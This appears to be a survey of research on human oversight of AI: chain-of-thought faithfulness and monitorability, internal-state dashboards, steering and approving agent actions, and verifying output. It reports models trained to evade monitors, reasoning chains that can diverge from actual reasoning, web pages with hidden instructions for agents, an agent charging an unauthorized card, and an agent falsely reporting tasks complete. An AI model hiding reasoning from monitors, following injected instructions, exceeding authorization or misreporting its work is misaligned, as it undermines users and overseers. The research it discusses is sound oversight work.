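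In a question about a dance class, removing "Let me calculate 25% of 16" changed a later sentence from a division by 4 to a multiplication by 0.25. The test counted this as an influence, although both calculations give 4. Participants mostly got this question right, but missing the influence would have made no practical difference to a reader.

The design also excluded the sentence right before the one in question, because a model may just rewrite that sentence if it is removed. This was sensible, but it removed many of the links that readers would find easiest. People's scores also varied by model, from 38% on DeepSeek-R1's chains to 21%, which is worse than guessing, on Qwen-3's.

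These were raw chains, but users of Claude or Gemini see summaries. A summary would almost certainly drop a sentence like "let me break this down step by step", even though that sentence changed what the model wrote next. So a summary may be easier to follow than the chain but give an even less accurate picture of how the model got from one step to the next.

### Is the written reasoning becoming less informative?

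Researchers at AI companies read chains of thought for a different reason, to catch models that misbehave. They call a model *monitorable* if an observer can identify particular properties of its actions, such as whether they will cause harm. The observer is usually another language model, but the trends these researchers have found also affect what users can learn.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) uses two indirect measures. The first is how well a model can reason without writing anything down. This ability improves as the underlying model gets better at predicting text, and some architecture changes improve it further. The second is how well a model can control what appears in its chain of thought. Reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can both increase this control. OpenAI calls both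 measures imperfect, but concludes that chains of thought will become less useful for monitoring as models become more intelligent.

Both abilities could make monitoring less reliable. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its steps may leave the important part of its reasoning out of the chain. A model with good control over its chain could write something that differs from its reasoning. That control also has a harmless use, since users might want to ask for reasoning in simpler words or a particular format.

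draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence for the first trend. The post also cites a press report that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that passes information through the same layers repeatedly. This lets a model do more work before it writes each token. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a report from the UK AI Security Institute, found that many of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening, some of them faster than expected.

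Developers may be able to slow or partly reverse this. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that rewards a model when its chain of thought is informative about its answer. The paper measures this by *mutual information*, which is how much reading the chain reduces uncertainty about the answer. If two answers are equally likely beforehand, a chain that makes the answer certain provides one bit of information.

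They tried this on three models whose earlier training had made their chains of thought less informative, for example by compressing them or by teaching the model to evade a monitor. All three became easier to monitor. In models whose chains of thought were still informative, the new training made unsafe responses easier to predict.

But a reader can sometimes predict an answer from a chain of reasoning that doesn't explain it. "I'll choose C" fully reveals the answer but gives no reason for it, and a false explanation that always matched the answer would also do well on this measure. So the training may help a user who wants to know why the AI chose C less than it helps a monitor that only has to predict an unsafe response.

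### Reading the model's internal state

An interface can also bypass the model's description of itself. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) read the internal state of a well-known open model directly and found estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. Their dashboard shows these estimates beside the chat as the conversation goes on and lets the user change them.

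For example, someone asking for help planning a holiday might see on the dashboard that the model estimates they have little money. The chatbot's answer may not mention this, and the user might never guess it from a list of cheap hotels. They can then change the estimate and see whether the suggestions change.

The standard tool for extracting such an estimate is a *probe*. A model's internal state at any moment is a long list of numbers. Researchers record these numbers during conversations with users whose education level, say, they already know, and train a simple classifier to tell the groups apart. A basic probe multiplies each number *h* by a weight *w* and adds up the results:

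score = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*h*ₙ

Suppose a high score means that the user went to university, and the state has only two numbers, 1 and 3. With weights of 2 and −1, the score is 2 − 3 = −1, so the probe estimates that the user did not go. A system can change the estimate by adding the weights to the state, which becomes 3 and 2. The score is now 6 − 2 = 4, and the model continues from the altered state as if it were talking to someone who went to university.

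A probe can find information that is present in a model but has no effect on its answers. Altering the model's state is a better test, because if the answers change too, the information probably matters. The dashboard has an advantage over a reasoning summary because users can test what it shows them by changing it.

Chen and colleagues also had people try the dashboard. Users appreciated seeing the chatbot's internal state, which helped them expose biased behavior and gave them a greater sense of control. The help in exposing bias is the more useful finding, since people can feel in control without getting better answers. A chain of thought may not provide that help if the model never writes down what it has inferred about the user.

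The dashboard covers much less than a chain of thought does. It shows four attributes that the researchers chose in advance, and it can't show how the model solved a problem or why it recommended one hotel over another. Extending it would require a reliable probe for each new attribute users might care about. Probes also make mistakes, and a precise-looking label may seem more certain than it is. The method needs access to the model's internal state, so for models like Claude or Gemini, only their developers could offer it.

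### What an unfaithful account is still good for

Some uses of displayed reasoning don't depend on whether it is faithful. Anyone can check the three divisions in Anthropic's example with a calculator, and if they are correct, 21 is the right answer however Claude found it. Readers can check a proof or a spreadsheet calculation in the same way. In these tasks the reasoning is an argument for the answer, and an argument can be sound even if the model didn't use it to reach the answer.

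Displayed reasoning can also reveal a misunderstanding. If a summary refers to calendar quarters and the user meant fiscal quarters, the user can correct this immediately. A summary that misstates what the model assumed does little harm here, because the correction still makes the request clearer. The user can then judge the new result without relying on the summary.

Reading a model's chain of thought can also give warning of misbehavior. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by a large group of researchers from AI companies, government and independent organizations, describes this as imperfect but worth doing. According to OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, it can be far more effective than watching only a model's actions and final output.

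However, a warning sign in the chain is much stronger evidence than the absence of one. Suppose an AI misbehaves in 1% of tasks, its chain shows signs of this 60% of the time, and 1% of the chains from its other tasks also look suspicious. A suspicious chain then raises the probability of misbehavior from 1% to about 38%. A clean chain lowers it only to about 0.4%, because four in ten cases of misbehavior would go unnoticed.

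*Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) points out that a monitor can miss a problem even when the chain of thought is faithful, because the task is too difficult for it to judge. In the paper's security test, a panel of language models had trouble even though it could see the correct answer. Users often ask an AI for help with subjects they know little about, so they may have the same difficulty with a long technical chain.

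Displayed reasoning is least useful for detecting whether something improper influenced an answer, such as the user's own opinion or the AI's guess about their income. A chain of thought that doesn't mention an influence is weak evidence that there was none, and a summary is probably weaker. Users can get better evidence with a simple version of the hint experiment. Someone who told the AI which of two job offers they preferred can start a new conversation, describe the offers without giving a preference, and see whether the advice changes. Repeating this a few times makes the comparison more reliable, because an AI can give different answers to the same question.

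## How can a user steer an AI agent while it works?

Some systems let users change an AI's work before it is finished, whereas editing a summary of its reasoning changes nothing. Steering image generators is hard because people can't follow the steps. An agent's steps are usually easier to follow, since it searches websites and presses buttons much as a person would, but it can also spend money and send email.

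### Changing an image partway through

*PromptPaint* (Chung and Adar, 2023) is a drawing program built around a diffusion model. Normally, one prompt guides every step from random noise to finished picture, but PromptPaint lets the user switch prompts partway through. The early steps tend to settle the overall shape and colors, and the later ones the details, so someone who starts with "a banana on the ground" and switches to "a futuristic car" gets a futuristic car shaped like a banana. The user can also stop generation, go back to an earlier step and continue from there with a different prompt.

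Switching prompts midway works because the program converts each prompt into a list of numbers that guides the model at every step. A new prompt replaces those numbers but leaves the half-finished image in place. When crowd workers compared five ways of adding a new idea to a picture, switching prompts kept the result closest to the original but added the least of the new idea. Sometimes even an early switch changed very little.

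Eight hobbyists and novices tried the program. Six thought switching produced interesting mixtures, but five had trouble using it, more than with any other function. The half-finished images were mostly noise, so people couldn't tell when to switch. Chung and Adar suggest using models that begin with large blocks of color and gradually sharpen them. A user could then see a blonde patch where the hair would be and recolor it.

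Switching prompts gives users control alignment but not means alignment. One participant worried about copyright in the images, which switching at a better moment wouldn't solve. Terry and colleagues point out that people may not be able to judge the means until they see a first result. For example, a user might need to see which sources most influenced an output before deciding which ones the system should avoid.

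People often care more about the means an agent uses than about controlling each action. For example, someone buying a laptop charger may care a great deal about which shop the agent buys from, but not about which buttons it presses.

### Editing the plan

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) presents an open-source research prototype from Microsoft. When a user types a request, the prototype proposes a numbered plan in ordinary language. In the paper's example, the request is "buy a charger for my Surface laptop", and the plan might include finding one on Amazon. The request is clear, but a user who knows that only Microsoft's own site officially sells the charger can change that step. The agent doesn't start until the user accepts the plan.

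Mozannar and colleagues chose to write the plan in sentences because users have to understand it to edit it. A computer program would have allowed more complicated instructions. While the agent works, the user sees its progress through the plan on one side of the screen and its web browser on the other. If the agent has to change the plan, it asks for approval again.

Editing a plan can also make it worse. In *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), 248 people did six everyday tasks with an agent in a simulated environment. Some could edit the agent's plan, some could correct its actions one at a time, some could do both, and some neither. The table shows how often the final result was correct.

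| Task and the agent's original plan | No involvement | Correcting actions | Editing the plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setting alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Exchanging currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Planning a trip (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

In the currency task, the plan put both required transactions in one step, but the agent could take only one action per step, so it always missed one. People could fix this by splitting the step, though few did. In the trip task, the plan was sound, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request. People could correct this only while the agent was working. In the alarm task, there was nothing to fix, and editing lowered the success rate. The differences in the overall averages were not significant. People who edited plans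 reported more mental effort and frustration.

In He and colleagues' study, the researchers wrote the tasks, so participants had no wishes of their own to add. Their edits could repair or damage a plan, but couldn't tell the agent anything new about what the user wanted. Seven of the 12 people who tried Magentic-UI edited plans to include their own preferences. Plan editing is probably most useful for adding this kind of information, just as the coding agents in *SWE-Proof* benefited from a specification only when it told them something they didn't know. The agent in He and colleagues' study also ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models. Better models should make fewer mistakes for users to repair, but users can still spoil a good plan.

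### Sharing the work

Participants in He and colleagues' study couldn't change the plan once the agent started, even if they noticed a missing step. *Cocoa* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2024) lets people move between planning and doing. It presents a document editor for scientists in which a plan appears as a list of steps. The scientist can assign each step to the agent or do it themselves, run the steps one at a time, and rewrite the rest of the plan after seeing the results of the first ones.

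Suppose a scientist is working with an agent whose first step is to find papers on a topic and whose second is to summarize their methods. If the agent misses an important paper, the scientist can add it before the summary starts. In an ordinary chat, the scientist might notice the omission only after reading the finished report, and then have to request another. In a lab study with 16 researchers, Feng and colleagues found that Cocoa was easier to steer than a chat interface and no harder to use. Seven researchers who used it in their own work for a week valued being able to decide which steps to do themselves.

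In Magentic-UI, the user and agent share the work less formally. The user can click inside the agent's browser at any time to take control immediately, then hand control back with a note about what they changed. The agent can also ask for help, for example with a CAPTCHA, but it is instructed to try everything else first.

Mozannar and colleagues estimated the value of this help by having a language model play the user on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark that requires web browsing, reading files and writing code. The agent answered 30.3% of the questions correctly when working alone and 51.9% with a simulated user who had a human-written method for solving each one. It asked this user for help on only 10% of the questions.

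Besides answering those requests, the simulated user commented on every plan and supplied the final answer on 18% of the questions, when the agent had none. Answering requests on 10% of the questions can't by itself explain a gain of almost 22 percentage points, so some of the gain must have come from the better plans or from the simulated user's own answers.

### Pausing at choices that belong to the user

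An agent may follow a request exactly and still make a choice the user would have wanted to make. *Morae* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a blind person who asked an agent for the cheapest sparkling water. Several flavors had the same lowest price, and the agent picked one without mentioning the others. In a week-long study of four blind or low-vision people, 75 tasks that the agent reported as complete had gone wrong in this way, and 107 more had gone wrong because the request left out something the agent needed, such as a travel date. Participants were interviewed about some of these tasks, and in 95% of cases they had not known about the other options.

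Peng and colleagues built Morae to pause at such points. At each step, it does the following:

1. If it still has to take an action that would reveal the options, such as sorting the products by price, it does that first.
2. It checks whether several options fit the request or whether the request is missing something important.
3. If so, and it has enough information for the user to make an informed choice, it pauses and shows a short form listing the options and how they differ.
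4. If it doesn't have enough information yet, it collects more. If there is nothing to decide, it carries on.

The first step matters because an agent that pauses too early asks about products it hasn't found yet. Sorting the products also lets the agent notice that there is a choice, which it must do before it can apply Horvitz's rule.

Morae and Operator, OpenAI's browsing agent, were compared on 256 test tasks, half of which called for a pause. On those, Morae succeeded 65.6% of the time and Operator 50.8%. On the other half, Morae did worse, with 44.8% success against Operator's 55.5%. Only 59.7% of Morae's pauses came at the right point in a task that needed one, and the rest were unnecessary or badly timed. It caught 69.8% of the choices it should have paused for.

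Ten other blind or low-vision people then tried Morae, Operator and TaxyAI, the simpler agent on which Morae is based. They completed an average of 5.5 tasks with Morae and 3.9 with Operator, and more of their choices matched their preferences when they used Morae. But they were slower, taking 129 seconds per task with Morae and 87 with Operator. Pausing may not explain all of the improvement, because Morae also played sounds for each action, while Operator showed pictures of a remote browser that participants had trouble checking with their screen readers.

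Participants disagreed about how often an agent should pause. One was happy to let it proceed alone but thought other blind users might want more pauses. Peng and colleagues propose scoring how much each step needs a pause, with a threshold that depends on the user and the kind of action. The agent would then pause more readily at a payment page than while scrolling.

### Approving, interrupting and undoing

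Magentic-UI asks for approval before taking actions that the user couldn't reverse. Its developers sorted every type of action into one of three groups. Uploading a file is always irreversible, so the user must approve it. Scrolling is never irreversible, so the agent goes ahead without approval. Clicking a button may be irreversible, since one button might open a menu and another might place an order, so a language model assesses whether each click needs approval.

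The 12 people in Mozannar and colleagues' study ran three tasks at once, one of which was to order a pizza. They wanted to approve payments, emails and subscriptions, but six saw no need to approve adding an item to the cart. Three were annoyed at having to approve changes to the plan that they had asked for themselves. Two preferred more approvals than were strictly necessary. Four wanted a third option besides yes and no, since a user might want the pizza delivered but to a different address.

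Users can steer an agent by interrupting it, but only if they are watching. Most people in the study didn't want to watch. One said that "watching what it's doing the whole time" defeats the purpose. Ten participants changed something while the agent was running, with mixed success, and one complained that the agent stuck to its original idea. Four asked for a way to go back to a finished step, correct it and rerun the task from there, mainly because they had been looking elsewhere when the mistake happened.

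PromptPaint can offer undo because an unfinished picture affects nothing outside the program. A web agent could go back to an earlier version of its plan, but any email it had sent would stay sent. Undo also depends on the user noticing the mistake, and a user who believes a false report of success has no reason to undo anything. In Peng and colleagues' week-long study, the agent reported completing 484 tasks but had completed only 189 of them correctly.

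### Attention and the number of requests

Each approval takes a little of the user's attention, and an agent that takes hundreds of actions can use it all up. For example, if a user will spend ten minutes in total on an agent's requests and needs 30 seconds to read one well enough to spot a mistake, they can check only 20 requests.

| Requests | Time for each | Share the user can read properly |
|---|---|---|
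| 10 | 60 seconds | 100% |
| 20 | 30 seconds | 100% |
| 50 | 12 seconds | 40% |
| 100 | 6 seconds | 20% |

If one request in 100 is harmful and nothing makes it stand out, the user has a 20% chance of reading it properly. Suppose a filter instead selects ten of the 100 actions for approval, lets the rest go ahead, and has a 70% chance of selecting the harmful one. The user can read all ten properly, so the chance of catching the harmful action rises to 70%. Under these assumptions, a filter is better than asking about everything if it selects the harmful action more than 20% of the time.

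Real users may glance at all the requests rather than read exactly 20 and ignore 80. Six seconds is enough to notice a $4,000 payment if the request states the amount clearly, but not enough to notice that a plausible plan is missing a step. In He and colleagues' study, between 80% and 89% of the people who couldn't edit the currency plan trusted it to work, although it failed every time. Even some of those who could edit plans didn't look closely. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

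People may also approve work they know is doubtful. One participant in the Magentic-UI study saw the agent looking up aquarium prices on an unofficial site, remarked that this defeated the point, and decided to trust it anyway. The same person felt confident leaving several tasks to run because the system seemed to have many safeguards. Approval requests can therefore make people less watchful even about actions that don't need approval.

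This evidence comes from short periods of use. The study by He and colleagues took each person about half an hour, the Magentic-UI sessions lasted an hour, and the longest trials of Morae and Cocoa lasted a week or less. These studies show that people miss mistakes and resent pointless requests, but they can't show how carefully someone reads a request after approving a thousand others.

### Which actions need the user's consent?

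Agents need to consider more than whether an action can be reversed. Terry and colleagues also consider cost and safety, and Long and Chilton add authority, arguing that whether an agent acts, asks or pauses should depend on what the user has authorized as well as on how uncertain the task is. The agent that charged a traveller's personal card had no uncertainty about which flight to book, and the charge might have been refundable, but nobody had authorized the agent to use that card.

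Here is how cost, reversibility and authority might apply to a shopping agent:

| Action | Possible loss | Can the user reverse it? | Has the user authorized it? | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scroll through products | None | Nothing to reverse | Yes, by making the request | Act |
| Add the requested item to the cart | Almost none | Yes | Yes, by making the request | Act and show the cart |
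| Choose between flavors at the same price | Small | Until the order goes out | No | Pause and list the options |
| Pay with the agreed card, within an agreed limit | Moderate | Perhaps, with a refund | Yes, in advance | Act and report the amount |
| Pay with a different card | Moderate | Perhaps, with a refund | No | Ask |
| Email the seller in the user's name | Hard to predict | No | Only if the user has seen the text | Ask |

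The payment with the agreed card shows how a plan can replace later requests for approval. If the user approves "spend up to $30 at this shop with this card" at the start, the agent doesn't have to stop at the payment page. The user also gives that decision more attention than they would if it were the fortieth request. The permission has to be specific, because "buy what you need" would authorize almost anything.

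The case for fewer checks is that people have limited attention and waste much of it on requests like the one about the cart. Each check also takes time, and people who step in can break something that was working, as in the alarm task. For these reasons, Mozannar and colleagues designed Magentic-UI to interrupt as little as possible, although it still interrupted users about the cart.

The case against dropping checks is that somebody has to choose which ones to drop. If a language model chooses, it will sometimes be wrong, and the user won't know, because they see no request whether or not one was needed. Morae missed three in ten of the choices it should have raised. Those were mostly matters of preference, but a model that judges whether a click is dangerous can also miss dangerous ones, and a malicious website could be designed to mislead it. Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI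 against such pages, which contained hidden instructions for AI agents. People who see fewer requests may also lose track of the task. Two participants in the Magentic-UI study had trouble working out what the agent had done when they came back to it.

Skipping checks is easier to justify for actions that are easy to reverse and do little harm if the agent fails to ask first. It is much harder to justify for payments, messages, deletions and anything beyond what the user authorized. For these, a fixed rule that requires approval is safer than the model's judgment, because a persuasive web page can influence that judgment but can't change the rule. The model can judge ambiguous actions, such as clicking an unfamiliar button, and should ask when it is unsure.

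Developers can also test whether the remaining approvals work. In a trial, they could include an occasional plainly wrong request, such as asking to buy two pizzas for someone who ordered one, and count how many people approve it. If most do, the approvals offer little protection, and the developers should ask less often or make each request easier to read.

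## How can users check and understand output they did not produce?

When an AI finishes a task, the user has to decide whether to accept the result. Terry and colleagues treat verifying an output and understanding it as separate needs. Experiments on verification suggest that people catch more mistakes when an interface makes checking much quicker than doing the task themselves. Explanations often don't make checking that quick, and they can make people more confident in wrong answers. Verifying a result also doesn't guarantee understanding it, since mathematicians can now be certain that some results are correct before anyone understands them.

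### Why checking is hard

Models can produce output much faster than people can review it. Terry and colleagues cite research in which people who used AI to generate music felt overwhelmed by how much it produced. Mathematicians faced the same problem on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI released 719 manuscripts on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, estimate very roughly that each result cost $100 to $1,000 in computing. But a specialist can spend months refereeing a single paper.

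Users also ask for help with things they don't know how to do, so they may miss mistakes or think good work is wrong. In 2016 the Go-playing program AlphaGo made a move that surprised even experts, who needed detailed analysis to see that it was excellent.

Mistakes in AI output can also be very small. Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026) reports that three of the October papers were taken down because of a sign error. A sign error changes one character in a long argument, and the surrounding text reads just as well as it would with the correct sign.

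Computer scientists have proved that no method can decide, for every program, whether it is correct. People can still check particular programs, and usually start by running them.

### Explanations that make an answer easier to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation improves a person's decision only to the extent that it helps them verify the AI's answer. For a single decision, Fok and Weld think it matters much less whether the explanation describes how the AI reached that answer.

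Suppose an AI says that a maze has a way out. The user would have to solve the maze to check this claim. If the AI also draws the path, the user only has to follow it and see that it crosses no walls.

Some mathematical problems have the same property. Suppose someone wants to know whether three colors are enough for a map of 20 countries if no two neighbors can share a color. Trying every coloring could require going through 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion. If the map has 40 borders, checking a proposed coloring takes 40 comparisons. But a faulty coloring doesn't prove that no good one exists, just as a proposed path that goes through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no exit.

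The same kind of explanation can help users check an AI's output on one task but not on another. If an AI answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence giving his birthplace in a trusted biography, the user only has to read that sentence. If it labels a film review as positive and highlights the praise for the special effects, the highlight may reassure the user even though the reviewer goes on to call the film terrible. To check the label, the user has to read the whole review, which was the original task.

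Fok and Weld collected 29 results from earlier experiments and checked whether people working with an AI did better than both people alone and the AI alone. People working with an AI did better in all five cases where Fok and Weld judged that the explanation allowed verification. They did better in only three of the other 24 cases, and in those three they also did better when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The split is suspiciously clean, since Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification, and did so after the results were published. But it fits the maze and film examples well.

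If users can tell perfectly whether an answer is right, even a poor AI is useful. Let *a* be the AI's accuracy and *h* the accuracy of a person working alone. The person accepts the AI's answer when it is right and does the task themselves when it is wrong, so together they get:

accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

In Fok and Weld's example, the AI is right only 10% of the time and the person 80%. Because the person can check the AI's answers, together they reach 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 82%. If the person couldn't check them, they would do better to ignore this AI.

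### When is a check worth the effort?

*Over-reliance* means accepting an AI's answer when it is wrong. Researchers have often blamed it on cognitive biases, but Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking against what they stand to gain, and skip checks that aren't worth the effort.

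They tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone. Some participants saw only the suggestion, and others also saw a highlighted path, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

The highlighted path reduced over-reliance in the largest mazes, 50 squares across, but had no clear effect in mazes 10 or 25 squares across. Small mazes are easy to solve without help, so the path saved little work. When the researchers gave the path in words ("left, left, up, right"), people over-relied as much as with no explanation. The words contained the same information, but people had to trace them through the maze one step at a time.

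In a small follow-up, the path turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong answer. People also over-relied less when a correct answer earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

A rough calculation shows when checking makes sense. Let *c* be the time a check takes, *t* the time it would take to do the task alone, and *L* the time lost by accepting a wrong answer. Assume that the check always finds a mistake and that the user then does the task themselves. The expected costs are:

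- Accepting without checking: (1 − *a*) × *L*
- Checking: *c* + (1 − *a*) × *t*
- Doing the task alone: *t*

Suppose the AI is right 80% of the time, a user needs ten minutes to do the task alone, and accepting a wrong answer wastes an hour. A user who accepts every answer without checking loses 12 minutes per task on average. A user who checks spends the time for the check plus an average of 2 minutes redoing the task when the answer is wrong. Checking therefore takes less time than accepting every answer if the check takes less than 10 minutes, and less time than doing the task alone if the check takes less than 8.

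If the AI improves to 98% accuracy, users who accept its output without checking lose only 1.2 minutes on average, and a check is worthwhile only if it takes less than a minute. So as models get better, users have good reason to check less, unless checks also get faster or mistakes do more harm. Fok and Weld make a related point about how researchers judge users. Someone who is right 60% of the time is sensible to trust an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even on the rare occasion when the AI is wrong.

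The maze studies show that low-effort checks can work under favorable conditions. Every wrong answer came with a path that visibly broke the rules, and participants had practiced with feedback. A real model can give a wrong answer with an explanation that contains no visible error.

Interfaces can also make people think harder, for example by making them wait before they see the AI's explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which this reduced over-reliance but also made people reject correct answers more often. People did best with the versions of the interface they liked and trusted least.

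### Running code and comparing outputs

Users can run a program and check what happens on the screen instead of reading hundreds of lines of code. A test shows how the program behaves on one input. In Fakhoury and colleagues' study, people who judged two tests picked the right program far more often.

Running a program shows only how it handles the cases the user tries. The faulty code in the astronaut spreadsheet ran, and some of its wrong answers looked reasonable. Users should try a case whose answer they already know and a few unusual ones, such as an empty list or an astronaut who never flew on the Shuttle.

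When a task has no right answer, the system can give the user something to compare the output with. Terry and colleagues suggest that if a user asks for a picture blending two painting styles, the system could also make one picture in each style. The user can then check whether the blend contains both styles. If one of the single-style pictures is poor, that suggests the model can't paint in that style.

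### Explanations and links to sources

Most chatbot answers are text, so users can't check them by running them. Chatbots usually support their answers with an explanation, and increasingly with links. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) measured how explanations and links each affected 308 people. Participants answered eight hard factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from an AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's answers using ChatGPT and Perplexity, and made half of them wrong.

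| What participants saw | Their accuracy when Theta was right | Their accuracy when Theta was wrong | Their confidence when Theta was wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% | 4.92 |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% | 5.47 |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% | 5.43 |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% | 5.61 |

Explanations made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. When Theta was wrong, explanations raised people's confidence and lowered their accuracy. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones, but when Theta was wrong, fewer than a third of participants who saw sources and no explanation answered correctly.

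Answers that come with both an explanation and sources, which many search chatbots give, are the most worrying. When Theta was wrong, people who saw both were barely more accurate than people who saw only the answer, but they were the most confident group. About 26% of them wanted to ask a follow-up question, compared with 65% of those who saw only the answer.

People seldom opened the sources, which is one reason the sources didn't help more. Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link. When Theta was wrong, only 37.0% of people who clicked were right, compared with 24.2% of those who had links but didn't use them. Those who clicked may also have been more careful to begin with. All the links were real and relevant, which users can't normally count on. A link that shows the exact supporting sentence, as in the Einstein example, would save the user from searching a long page for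 it.

These results don't mean that chatbots should stop explaining their answers, because Theta was right only half the time, far less often than current models on questions like these. If people responded the same way to an AI that was right 90% of the time, the table implies that they would average about 74% with explanations and sources, 72% with explanations alone, 69% with sources alone and 63% with neither. Someone who copied every answer would score 90%. By the same arithmetic, sources alone are the better choice only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. But averages are a poor guide when a single mistake could do serious harm, and explanations made those mistakes harder to catch.

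### Separate claims and uncertain passages

A long answer is easier to check in pieces. If an answer contains 20 claims and each has a 97% chance of being right, independently of the others, the chance that all of them are right is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. If only four of the claims affect the user's decision, an interface that lists the claims separately lets the user check just those four.

Listing claims can also expose contradictions. Theta wrongly answered that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. Compared side by side, those figures show that Brazil has about half. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves like this, and people accepted those answers 69.7% of the time, compared with 83.3% for wrong answers with consistent explanations. The contradictions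 helped, but most people missed or ignored them. Kim and colleagues suggest that software could find and highlight contradictions, though they did not test this.

Checking each claim in an answer separately can miss problems with the answer as a whole. Every claim can be true while the conclusion doesn't follow from them, or while the answer omits a fact that would have changed the user's mind. For example, a travel plan can list correct flight times and hotel prices but fail to mention that the traveler needs a visa.

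An interface can also mark the passages most likely to be wrong. It might identify them using the model's own probabilities, differences between repeated answers, or criticism from a second model. Good marks let users catch more mistakes with the same amount of attention.

But the tool leaves any mistakes it misses unmarked, and the user may take the lack of marks as a sign that the text is safe. If a model is consistently wrong about something, its output will show no sign of uncertainty. Experiments with uncertainty marks have had mixed results. According to Kim and colleagues' review, some kinds help people decide when to rely on an AI and others don't.

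### The Kepler proof

Terry and colleagues use a proof of the Kepler conjecture as an example of output that even experts can't verify. The conjecture is that no way of packing equal balls fills more space than the pyramid a grocer makes with oranges, which fills about 74%. In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof that relied on long computer calculations. Twelve referees for the *Annals of Mathematics* worked on it for four years and concluded that they could not certify it.

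The paper leaves out the outcome. Hales started a project called Flyspeck to rewrite his proof in a form that a computer could check line by line. The project finished in 2014 and confirmed that the proof was correct, using the proof checkers HOL Light and Isabelle.

The referees had tried to verify the proof by understanding it. The computer verified it without understanding it, and its confirmation gave mathematicians no new insight into why the grocer's pyramid is best. The referees' experience suggests that people can understand the plan of a proof well and still be unable to rule out a mistake somewhere in the calculations. Understanding a result therefore doesn't guarantee having verified it, though Terry and colleagues seem to imply that it does when they call comprehension the stronger requirement.

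### What a proof checker leaves to people

Lean, the proof checker that OpenAI used for its October results, is a programming language for writing mathematical statements and proofs. A proof in Lean breaks the argument into very small steps, and a small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows from the rules of logic, the axioms and earlier results. This check catches mistakes like the sign error in the withdrawn papers.

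Lean can't check whether a statement is the one people meant. For example, someone might write the claim that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes as "for every odd number *n* greater than 5, there are primes *p*, *q* and *r* such that *n* − *p* − *q* − *r* = 0". This looks right but is too weak, because Lean's natural numbers have no negatives and 7 − 11 gives 0. The primes 11, 2 and 2 therefore satisfy the condition for 7, and any prime larger than *n* works in place of 11 for other values of *n*. Lean would accept a short proof of this statement, but the proof wouldn't show anything about sums of primes. GPT-4's specification for finding shared elements was too weak in the same way.

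A person who understands the subject still has to read the formal statement, the definitions it depends on and the axioms the proof assumes. This is usually far less work than reading the proof. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* calculates that a reader had to check twelve formal statements instead of 249 pages. Fermat's Last Theorem is a more extreme case. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* (2026) reports that Anthropic's agents wrote about 13 million lines of code to formalize its proof in September. The theorem itself states only that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is greater than 2.

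But somebody has to do this reading, and it takes time for a large release. About 42% of OpenAI's results from 6 October came with Lean proofs. Four days later, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

### Correct proofs that nobody understands yet

On 18 October 2026, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge had proposed in 1991. A wave can focus very strongly at one moment, but the conjecture says that this can't last, so the focusing is much weaker at a typical moment. The proof also settles two other central conjectures, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture, in every dimension. OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day and published both on 26 October.

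Lean established that the proof is correct, but people who work on waves also want to know why it works and what else they can do with it. According to *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破* (Yang, 2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, the key step is a newly constructed auxiliary equation. Lean can confirm every line about that equation without showing how to think of it or whether a similar one would solve a different problem.

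OpenAI treats this as work still to be done. Its *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026) calls the manuscripts "a form of raw research data". OpenAI asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organize groups to understand the new results. Yang reports that, for local smoothing, the experts advised OpenAI to publish the proof immediately. Three specialists agreed to lead the work of checking, studying and explaining another result in the same release, which disproved a long-standing assumption about how hard certain computing problems are.

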